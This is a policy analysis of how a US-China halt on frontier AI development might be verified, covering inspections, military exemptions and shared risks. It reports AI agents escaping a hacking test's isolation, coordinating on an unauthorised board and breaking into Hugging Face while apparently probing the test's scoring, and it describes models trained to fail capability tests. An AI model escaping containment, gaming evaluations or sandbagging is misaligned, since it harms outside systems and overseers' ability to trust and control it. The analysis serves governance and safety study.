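American officials faced a similar problem with nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. In 1964 Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson could not see how to get assurance that these were not disguised weapons tests without revealing the technology of American devices.

The host could reduce the exposure by allowing tests only on an invented network with standard software, and by reporting only whether the model passed. But these limits would make cheating easier. The host could present an older model and keep its best one elsewhere. It could also under-test the model, or train it to fail on tasks that resembled the test. A failed test would be weak evidence that the model lacked the capability, since under a capability trigger the host would often want the model to fail.

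A state might also refuse a test only to protect its methods. As in Iraq, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was hiding a violation, and a suspicious rival would probably assume it was.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss a technical way to protect secrets during inspections. Some AI chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can run only code both sides have approved and keep each side's secret data hidden from the other. Inspectors could also check that the model they tested had the same code and weights as the one in use. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state, and that the science of testing models is still immature. A sealed test also would not reveal a second model that the host has not declared.

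### What each method reveals and misses

Scher and Thiergart's survey covers many ways to check compliance with an AI agreement. Some require access to the model or its code, while others involve examining only the hardware or the people.

| Method | Needs access to the model? | What it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Yes | Hacking methods, likely targets, unreported flaws | Models the host withholds, and abilities the test fails to bring out |
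| Counting chips and measuring power | No | Where computing capacity is and how much there is | What the chips are doing, and any smuggled chips |
| Inspecting data centres | Only for some checks | Site layout and security, and sometimes code | Undeclared sites |
| Intelligence collection | No | Only what spies and satellites can find | Much of what happens inside a building |
| Exchanging test results | No | Scores and some testing methods | Whatever the host leaves out |

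Inspectors could start at once by visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none were removed. Eventually, servers around the world could check each chip's reported location by timing its replies. This would spare the host a visit and might reveal only the chip's general area, but a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake its position.

Measuring a site's power use exposes little, though a large electricity supply may suggest a large data centre. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings can show what the chips are doing if a state is trying to deceive the inspectors. The readings become more useful if inspectors can briefly see the code, but that access may expose secrets.

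The host of a data-centre inspection could keep a register of the work its chips did, and inspectors could check whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a forbidden training run. They could verify the register by repeating a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trusted, but no such data centre exists yet. Even a sample of an intelligence agency's work might reveal too much.

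Limiting the connections between chips looks more promising. Inspectors might let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors would need to see the hardware but not the code. Scher and Thiergart also describe tamper-resistant processors, attached to AI chips, that could confirm what a chip was doing without revealing its data. In November 2024 they thought one version could be ready in under two years, though most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research.

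Developers are getting better at spreading a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might together complete a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. That would bring them into more military and intelligence buildings, increasing the exposure of secrets that made governments reluctant to accept inspection.

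Intelligence collection needs no cooperation from the host, and Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to make more agreements possible. But a government that accuses a rival of cheating may have to reveal how it found out, and so lose the source. Collection also works better against open societies. American companies publish a great deal about their models and data centres, so China can learn much without inspectors, while the United States would need more cooperation from China. The same imbalance existed in the Cold War, when the United States pressed for inspections and the Soviet Union resisted.

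Staff interviews and whistleblower protection also require no access to the model, and Scher and Thiergart think both are likely to work. Employees of a classified programme would risk prison by talking, so inspectors would probably learn more about companies than about armies from these methods.

An international body could inspect on everyone's behalf and report only whether each state was complying. In principle this would remove the trade-off, but the states would have to trust the body to keep their secrets and to report violations. After the CIA's infiltration of the inspections in Iraq, China would have reason to distrust such a body.

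Exchanging test results is the easiest step politically, and the new US-Chinese talks already cover testing practices. Each side chooses what to send, so the exchange exposes little but can't detect cheating. It could still help two governments that would each prefer to stop if they knew the other was worried too.

Methods that work without access to the model can therefore help verify a halt, but they can't show that a classified model has the trigger capability. This matters a great deal if a secret programme is ahead, but less if a commercial model reaches that capability first, because anyone with access could test it and the halt would then bind both states. Hardware checks would also miss some progress during the halt, since better tools or modest further training might improve a model's hacking without a large training run.

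## Including or exempting military and intelligence programmes

Many of these inspection problems would disappear if a halt left out armed forces and intelligence services. Several laws and treaties contain such an *exemption*, a clause that excludes some actor or purpose from their limits. An exemption would make a halt easier to sign, but the halt might then not cover the programmes each government most fears in its rival.

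A *state programme* is AI development that a government's military or intelligence services run themselves or buy under a classified contract. Negotiators could treat such programmes in at least five ways.

| Option | What a state would have to do | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | Stop classified training when the trigger fires, and let outsiders test classified models | Show inspectors an older model |
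| Full exemption | Stop only its companies | Move the work into a classified contract |
| Declared and monitored exemption | Reveal where its exempt programme is and how big, and stay under a ceiling | Use the exempt site for forbidden training |
| Joint international programme | Give up national development and share control of a common project | Hire the project's staff for a secret one |
| Limit on computing power, whoever owns it | Declare every large cluster, including military ones | Hide chips, or find methods that need fewer |

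The reason for a halt most directly supports including military and intelligence programmes, because a model that escapes its operators is as dangerous in a ministry as in a company. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, want arms control to deal with military AI directly. They work at a US government laboratory but write in their own names. They suspect that it is too early for binding limits, but say states could start exchanging information sooner.

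Full exemption has the most official support, since European governments chose it for both of their main agreements on AI. Nuclear inspectors already have rules for a declared exemption. Support for a joint programme comes mostly from researchers. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

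A joint programme has a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own and run all dangerous nuclear work, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. The United States and China would probably have the same argument over who hands over its models first.

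### What existing clauses exempt

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to make nuclear weapons, but it doesn't forbid them to use nuclear material for other military purposes. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the model for their inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes how a state can take material out of inspection for a "non-proscribed military activity". The state must promise not to make weapons with the material and to keep the agency informed of how much is outside inspection. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency must agree to the arrangement, but its agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

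Submarine fuel is the usual example of a military exemption. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for non-explosive military use. No state had used it when Australia announced in 2021 that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. The reactors run on uranium enriched enough for a bomb. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and to take the reactors as sealed units. Paragraph 14 requires none of these promises, so a less trusted state could use it without making them. In 2018 Iran told the IAEA that it had decided to build nuclear propulsion for ships.

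An AI version of the nuclear exemption would let a ministry take a stated number of chips, or a stated model, out of inspection for a stated purpose. It would be weaker because inspectors can measure uranium when it leaves and when it comes back, but a ministry could return a model and keep a copy.

The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have a much wider exemption than its other members, because the treaty doesn't oblige them to accept inspection at all. The United States volunteered for inspection but excluded facilities linked to "activities with direct national security significance". This arrangement is the closest precedent for what a great power might demand in an AI agreement.

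The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts certain purposes but no actors. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop or use chemical weapons, and this covers their armies. A toxic chemical doesn't count as a weapon if a state holds it for a permitted purpose and in quantities that suit that purpose. The permitted purposes include medicine, law enforcement, protection against chemical weapons, and "military purposes not connected with the use of chemical weapons". Each state may also hold no more than one tonne in total of the deadliest agents.

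A ban on chemical weapons can exempt defensive work because the few grams an army needs to test gas masks are easy to tell apart from a stockpile for war. Quantity can't separate defensive from offensive hacking in this way, because the same AI model would be used to search a ministry's own network for holes and to search a rival's.

The Biological Weapons Convention also permits protective work but does not specify quantities. The Soviet Union hid much of its secret programme inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug maker.

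Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, "with or without modification" and regardless of who operates them. A defence ministry could therefore install an unaltered copy of a commercial model for military use only, and the Act would not apply to that copy, though it would still cover the company's civilian copy. France was among the governments that pressed for the exclusion.

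The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, included almost as broad an exemption in its 2024 convention on AI. A party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

These European exclusions leave some people less protected, but the rules still work in the cases they cover. A halt can allow fewer exceptions, because a single exempt training run could produce the model the agreement was meant to prevent.

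### The White House accord

The newest American instrument, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, needs no exemption for military and intelligence programmes because all its commitments fall on companies. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board.

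According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company must ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The phrase "in unintended ways" would matter to an intelligence agency, because a break-in the agency orders is intended.

The outside auditor is the strongest of the four layers, but it may not cover classified work. The government doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company presumably picks its own. An auditor without a security clearance couldn't check what a company does on a classified network.

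The White House has since set deadlines. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, citing Reuters, reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and that their board committees are to meet by 31 January 2027. Mahmood objects that the accord is not legally binding and ignores autonomous weapons. The signatories did agree that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so in the same terms, the law would still not cover what the government does with its own models.

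### What the draft halt agreement provides

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute contains no military exemption. Under Article IV each government promises "to not conduct training runs above these thresholds" and not to allow any in its jurisdiction. This includes classified runs. Article II treats any unauthorised development that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a state couldn't defend a secret run by saying that it was only meant to improve logistics. The ban on research that would lead towards superintelligence also applies to government laboratories.

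The rules for medium-sized runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, would probably alarm a defence ministry more. Before such a run, the state must give the treaty's technical body all the training code and supervised access to all the training data. An American and a Chinese inspector must then approve the run in writing, both in person. The Pentagon would therefore need a Chinese inspector's approval to train a classified model well below today's frontier. Inspectors couldn't take data away, and the draft requires safeguards against leaks, but the technical body could ask for a copy of the finished model.

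Article IV also contains a small capability trigger. If monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" during one of these runs, the technical body can order a pause and extend it to a whole class of runs. This too applies to state programmes.

No state can grant itself an exception, but the technical body may authorise larger runs for activities that its director considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The United States and China, the initial members of the treaty's Executive Council, can each veto such a decision, so an American exception for military planning would need Chinese consent.

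Scher and colleagues make their main concession in Article VII, which allows lighter inspection of sites that are sensitive for national security, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. They explain that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, some of which exceed the size limit but are unrelated to AI. They also admit that unequal checks could damage the agreement if other members thought them unfair.

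A second, less obvious concession concerns challenge inspections, which a state can request if it suspects a secret site. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval, but the council has to approve by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own military bases. Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council votes to stop it.

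Only outside pressure remains. The United States and China would keep spying on each other, and member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. As a last resort, a state could sabotage or bomb another's AI hardware, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. That threat might frighten a small country, but it is hard to believe between two nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues concede that states may not be able to see what happens inside each other's military facilities. The text of their draft covers state programmes completely, but its enforcement comes close to giving the United States and China a monitored exemption.

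### A halted company and a classified contract

Suppose a halt had a European-style exemption for work done exclusively for national security. A hypothetical company has 200,000 H100-class chips, and its new model has just triggered the halt by passing the agreed hacking test. The company has finished 40% of a 10²⁷ FLOP training run for its next model. Domestic law now forbids it to continue the run.

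- In week 2 the defence ministry signs a classified contract for cyber-defence tools and leases half the chips, which stay in the same building behind a new fence.
- In week 4, 150 engineers move to the classified project.
- In week 5 the company copies the new model and the unfinished one onto the ministry's network.
- In week 6 the training run resumes.

The small number of engineers is realistic. Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with an enormous budget to build a frontier model. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 chips perform about 10²⁰ operations a second. The remaining 60% of the run would take about 70 days, so the ministry would have the next model about 16 weeks after the halt began.

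Nobody in this example has broken the agreement, and the company can truthfully announce that it has stopped. On the open side of the fence, foreign inspectors find 100,000 chips being used to answer customers' questions. On the other side they can measure heavy power use, but the exemption makes it legal. The exemption therefore weakens the checks on everyone, because inspectors can no longer treat a large hidden cluster as evidence of a violation.

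The rival government can also see the power readings and would probably sign a similar contract. Both countries would then be racing again, with fewer people watching. Outside evaluators such as METR would lose access, and safety staff without clearances would stay behind. When the halt ended, the engineers would return to the company knowing how they had built the new model.

Drafters could narrow an exemption for military and intelligence programmes by barring a halted company's chips and models from exempt work. Similarly, under paragraph 14 of the nuclear rules, a state can't withdraw material that it has separately promised to use only for peaceful purposes. Inspectors could trace the chips by their serial numbers, but they would have little chance of tracing a copied model file. A ban on engineers changing jobs would be unpopular and easy to evade.

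A ceiling on the exempt programme's chips would help more. With only 1,000 chips, the full 10²⁷ FLOP run would take about 32 years. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, the same 1,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in about 14 months. The ceiling would have to drop every year, and an exempt laboratory that was free to do research could make it ineffective sooner. A ministry that wanted to run models for a whole army would also ask for far more than 1,000 chips.

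### Anthropic and "all lawful purposes"

The hypothetical contract depends on a company's work passing easily to the state. In the United States, much of that work already does. Under the June executive order, the government can examine the most advanced models before release if the developers agree. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors have formed partnerships with prominent AI companies. They define a military AI system as one that armed forces develop, operate or use. An exemption based on that definition would cover most of the leading American models, because the Pentagon already uses them.

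Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how little a company can do to restrict military use of its AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic refused to let its model Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on terms that allowed use for "all lawful purposes". It argued that elected governments and the law, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Anthropic replied that surveillance law had not caught up with AI and that its models weren't reliable enough to control weapons unsupervised.

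Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Officials also raised the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The threats were inconsistent, since officials were implying both that Claude was a danger and that it was indispensable. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label. Within hours OpenAI had its own agreement for classified work, which it said contained similar limits. The next day the United States went to war with Iran, using Maven, which relied partly on Claude.

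Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related measure. The Air Force issued its contradictory orders to its contractors that summer.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how to use a model, and it never asked the company to train a forbidden one. The courts also showed that an American company can resist. But when Anthropic refused, a competitor took its place the same day, so a halt can't depend on individual companies refusing. A government that considered compelling a company to supply an existing model might well consider compelling it to finish the next one. If a halt exempted national security, training that next model would be a lawful purpose.

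American negotiators would assume that the Chinese state has even more control over its companies. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. An exemption for Chinese state programmes could in practice cover any Chinese laboratory the government chose.

### What an exemption buys

The main argument for an exemption is that the United States and China may not sign a halt without one. In 2024 they agreed to restrict AI control of nuclear weapons, as Scher and colleagues note, and in November 2026 Trump and Xi reached an understanding on human involvement in major military operations. But neither government has agreed to limit how capable its own military models become, and a retired official called giving up even one model, Mythos, "unilateral disarmament". A halt with an exemption could still be worthwhile, because companies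 own most of the chips and employ most of the people who can train frontier models. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that large secret state facilities probably didn't exist yet. Stopping the companies would also help keep dangerous models from spreading to criminals, a goal both governments share.

The case for an exemption relies on state programmes being small, but they are small because governments can buy from companies. If a halt closed the companies' laboratories and left the classified ones open, money and staff would move to the classified ones, and those programmes would grow. Work on the most dangerous systems would then take place where the fewest outsiders could notice a mistake. The 1963 test ban is a precedent, because it allowed underground tests and the superpowers moved their testing underground. A comprehensive ban was not adopted until 1996 and has never entered into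 force.

Great powers also may not always insist on an exemption. The United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors count their missiles, and the Chemical Weapons Convention binds the American, Russian and Chinese armies. These states accepted rules covering their most secretive armed services when the rules bound the other side equally and let inspectors see only what they needed to.

A narrower exemption would cover using models but not training them. Armed forces could keep running their existing models, including those for hacking and planning, on classified networks without foreign inspection. The limit on training would apply to every large cluster, whoever owned it. Inspectors would use only hardware checks that need no access to the model, so both sides could keep some secrets.

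The narrower exemption would share the weaknesses of those checks, which can miss hidden clusters and can't show that a classified model has reached the trigger capability first. It also wouldn't satisfy a government that mainly objects to losing the next model. Such a government might sign a halt with a full exemption, but its agencies would keep training, and its rival would have a strong reason to do the same.

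## AI risks that the United States and China both fear

A government reluctant to give up its next AI model might still do so if it feared the model more than falling behind and thought its rival had the same fear. The dangers most likely to have this effect are *shared risks*, harms that would reach both rivals and that neither could exploit.

A danger counts as a shared risk only if it would harm both countries, neither could aim it at the other, and neither would lose much power by preventing it. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 met the first condition, since it locked computers in both countries. It did not meet the third, because it relied on an attack method that the National Security Agency had wanted to keep for itself. An AI system that excels at strategy does not meet the second, since a country that has one can use it against the other.

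The third test depends on what prevention involves. If both governments fear a model that teaches amateurs to make a weapon, they can order companies to block such answers, and their armed forces would lose almost nothing. If they stop all training, they also give up the next generation of hacking and planning tools. The United States and China could therefore fear the same risk and still disagree about a halt.

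### What the two governments have said

The United States and China have not published a signed agreement on AI risk. The record consists of each government's own summaries and remarks by American officials, and the two sides' accounts don't always match.

The oldest and firmest statement of a shared fear dates from 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed to develop military AI prudently. They signed nothing, but both governments included the nuclear commitment in their published summaries of the meeting.

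The next step came at Donald Trump's summit with Xi in Washington in September 2026. The two countries' trade teams had met from 20 to 23 September. They set up an AI dialogue and held its first session, according to China's Ministry of Commerce, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The White House announced the dialogue in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry gave its version in an eight-point list of results, described in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

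| | White House | Chinese ministries |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence" dialogue, a term both leaders agreed to use | AI dialogue, though China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Setting | A result of Xi's state visit | Part of the trade talks, under Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| Next session | By November 2026 | Before the end of November |
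| Incidents | A communication channel | A communication channel |

The two versions agree on the subject, timing and channel of the dialogue. They place it in different settings, but these are compatible because the trade talks helped prepare for the state visit. They also differ on the name. The White House reported an agreement on wording that Beijing has only politely acknowledged. This difference is small, but it is a reason for caution about larger agreements that only one side has reported.

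Neither version makes clear what the channel is for. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A more basic problem, the American trade representative Jamieson Greer said in ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*, is that most governments have no AI department, so officials don't know whom to call.

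Bessent has come closest to naming the shared risks. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he said future talks could cover how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Both dangers come from outside the two governments, which is probably why they are easy to discuss.

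Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. He also expected the two sides to exchange advice on keeping human judgment in command of the technology. In the same speech, he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes. Later in the interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. A Reuters report in The Straits Times quotes both versions. The first covers every decision, but under the second an AI system could choose each target once a general had approved the operation. Volný's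 *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same question and notes that the American administration has not answered it.

Beijing has not published either version. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control. Volný reports that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. After Lima, Beijing included the nuclear commitment in its own summary, so its silence this time may well mean it agreed to less than Bessent described.

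Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent did not make clear whether a written mechanism exists, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI*.

Trump's announcement of "joint guardrails" on 20 November gave just as little detail. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The announcement was a change of tone for Trump, who had long said that regulation would help China win. He explained it by saying that super intelligence "may be too super". Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump,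 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The dialogue could be fragile because it is part of the trade talks. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, a move Chinese ministries opposed. Trade officials can exchange concessions, which may be useful, but they don't control the classified programmes that a halt would have to cover.

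### China's policy documents

China's official documents describe loss of control more plainly than its leaders do. The most important of these is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee has published every September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes how the first two versions treated loss of control.

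- The 2024 version said nobody could rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.
- The 2025 version, Framework 2.0, said this might follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It added the prevention of loss of control as a principle of governance.

An expert commentary on the regulator's website said that the new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

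The third version, National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), warns in its preface that AI has made cyber attacks more automated and larger in scale. It also says that AI is starting to speed up its own progress through recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the pace and direction of this progress go beyond what humans can predict and control. A Chinese government document now describes the danger that motivates the proposal to make automated AI research a trigger.

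These passages are weaker evidence of what Beijing would agree to. The same framework calls innovation and development "the first priority". It is guidance, not law, though Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law professor interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), says regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. Research institutes and companies helped write it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), so the wording doesn't necessarily reflect the military's views.

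In July Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". The phrase has since appeared in most Chinese statements on the subject, including the foreign minister's. It is broad enough to cover both a runaway system and a chatbot that gives politically unacceptable answers.

### The Beijing red lines

Scientists from China and the West have agreed on far more specific limits. In March 2024 a group that included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University met in Beijing and published five red lines for AI systems.

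- No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- No system should be able to carry out, by itself, cyber attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

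They also asked governments to require developers to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration is a much lighter duty than a halt, but it would need the same kind of thresholds.

The list is useful evidence that Chinese and American concerns overlap, but its signatories could not commit their governments. Agreement on the cyber line was also easier for scientists, who did not have to answer to an intelligence service and so could agree to forbid a capability that both countries' intelligence services are trying to obtain. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, says that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and prioritise them.

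### Biological weapons in private hands

A model that helped a terrorist group make a contagious disease would threaten everyone. Neither government needs such a model for this work, because each has trained biologists. China warned in its 2024 framework that AI could greatly reduce the knowledge non-experts need to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the Trump administration lists the same risk as a topic for the talks.

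The evidence that current models give amateurs this ability is limited. The best experiment is the randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code. About half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

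| | With AI models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no measurable difference to the main result. But only nine people finished the sequence, so the trial could not have detected a modest effect. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with anything from no help to a worrying amount of it. The models were also more than a year old by the time governments began to talk about guardrails.

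Anthropic's safety policy separates two levels of biological danger, CB-1 and CB-2, named after "chemical and biological". A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons capable of a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can help more expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than past disasters such as Covid-19. Since May 2025 Anthropic has released its strongest models with extra safeguards against CB-1 misuse, which it could no longer rule out. In June 2026 it said that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

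CB-1 fits the definition of a shared risk better than CB-2 does, because CB-1 is mainly about amateurs, whom both governments want to stop, while CB-2 describes work that a state laboratory might want to do. A contagious disease is hard to confine to an enemy, but a government could vaccinate its own soldiers first or use a germ such as anthrax, which barely spreads from person to person. The secret Soviet biological programme shows that a state can want such weapons after renouncing them. Vaccine research also draws on much of the same knowledge, so neither country would gladly give up all of that knowledge.

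Preventing CB-1 misuse would burden China more than the United States. American laboratories mostly keep their strongest models on their own computers, where they can block dangerous requests. Chinese developers often release open-weight models, which lack this safeguard. An agreement to keep dangerous biological help from amateurs would therefore restrict how Chinese developers usually release models, and Beijing might suspect that that was its purpose.

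Shared harm also doesn't guarantee cooperation. Covid-19 killed people in both countries, yet their governments spent much of the pandemic accusing each other of causing it.

### AI systems that escape their operators

Loss of control was a forecast until July 2026, when agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated. METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

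The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had a week to decide whether the United States was attacking it. An incident channel would have been useful if OpenAI had told its government quickly and Chinese officials had believed the explanation. They would have had reason to doubt it, because a government that had attacked deliberately would also say its model did it by accident.

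The risk extends to Chinese models. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got past the restrictions of a closed test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, to analyse the July break-in because it found the more tightly restricted American models less useful for the work.

Both governments have since named almost the same behaviour as a danger. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about models that escape test environments and attack real systems outside. The Standard reported this in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, another version of the Reuters story. Since May, Chinese policy has required developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper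 behaviour. China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. On 3 December American officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies are to announce by the end of the month how they will ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

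The United States and China arrived at similar rules without negotiating them, which is the best evidence in the record of a shared risk. But the rules are domestic and concern containment, and none of them requires a developer to stop training.

Loss of control passes the second test more easily than the other risks do. Nobody can aim a system that ignores its operators, and no army would want one. The first test is harder to pass because the incidents so far have been local. The Hugging Face break-in harmed no one in China as far as is publicly known, and a rival might even welcome an American company's embarrassment. Only a much more capable system, able to keep itself running and spread, would clearly threaten both countries, and officials disagree about how likely that is. Trump has consistently dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to Mint's *US-China set up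 SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

How to prevent AI agents from escaping depends on why they escape. If the cause is careless test design, better isolation will fix it, and both countries can build that without slowing AI development. If more capable models find ways around any isolation their developers can build, only a limit on capability would help. The Hugging Face case fits both explanations, because the isolation failed and the agents were good enough at hacking to exploit the failure.

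### AI in nuclear command

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm. A system that launched automatically in response to the warning would have started a nuclear war that neither side wanted.

A mistaken nuclear launch caused by AI is one of the clearest risks the two countries share, because it would devastate both and neither could use a false alarm as a weapon against the other. Leaders give up little by promising to keep a human in charge of launches, since they want to make that decision themselves. The United States, Britain and France made this promise in 2022, and China joined them at Lima in 2024.

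However, a state that fears its leaders would die in a first strike has a reason to automate its response. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure that an order to retaliate would go out even if its commanders were dead, though officers in a bunker still had to send it. China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, so it may worry more about losing them in a first strike and could find faster warning systems attractive.

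The Lima commitment also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so both sides remain free to use AI to detect missiles, interpret the warning and recommend a response. A president with a few minutes to decide might keep formal control and still do what the AI recommended. None of the language models in Payne's war games ever chose a concession, which is not reassuring about the advice they would give.

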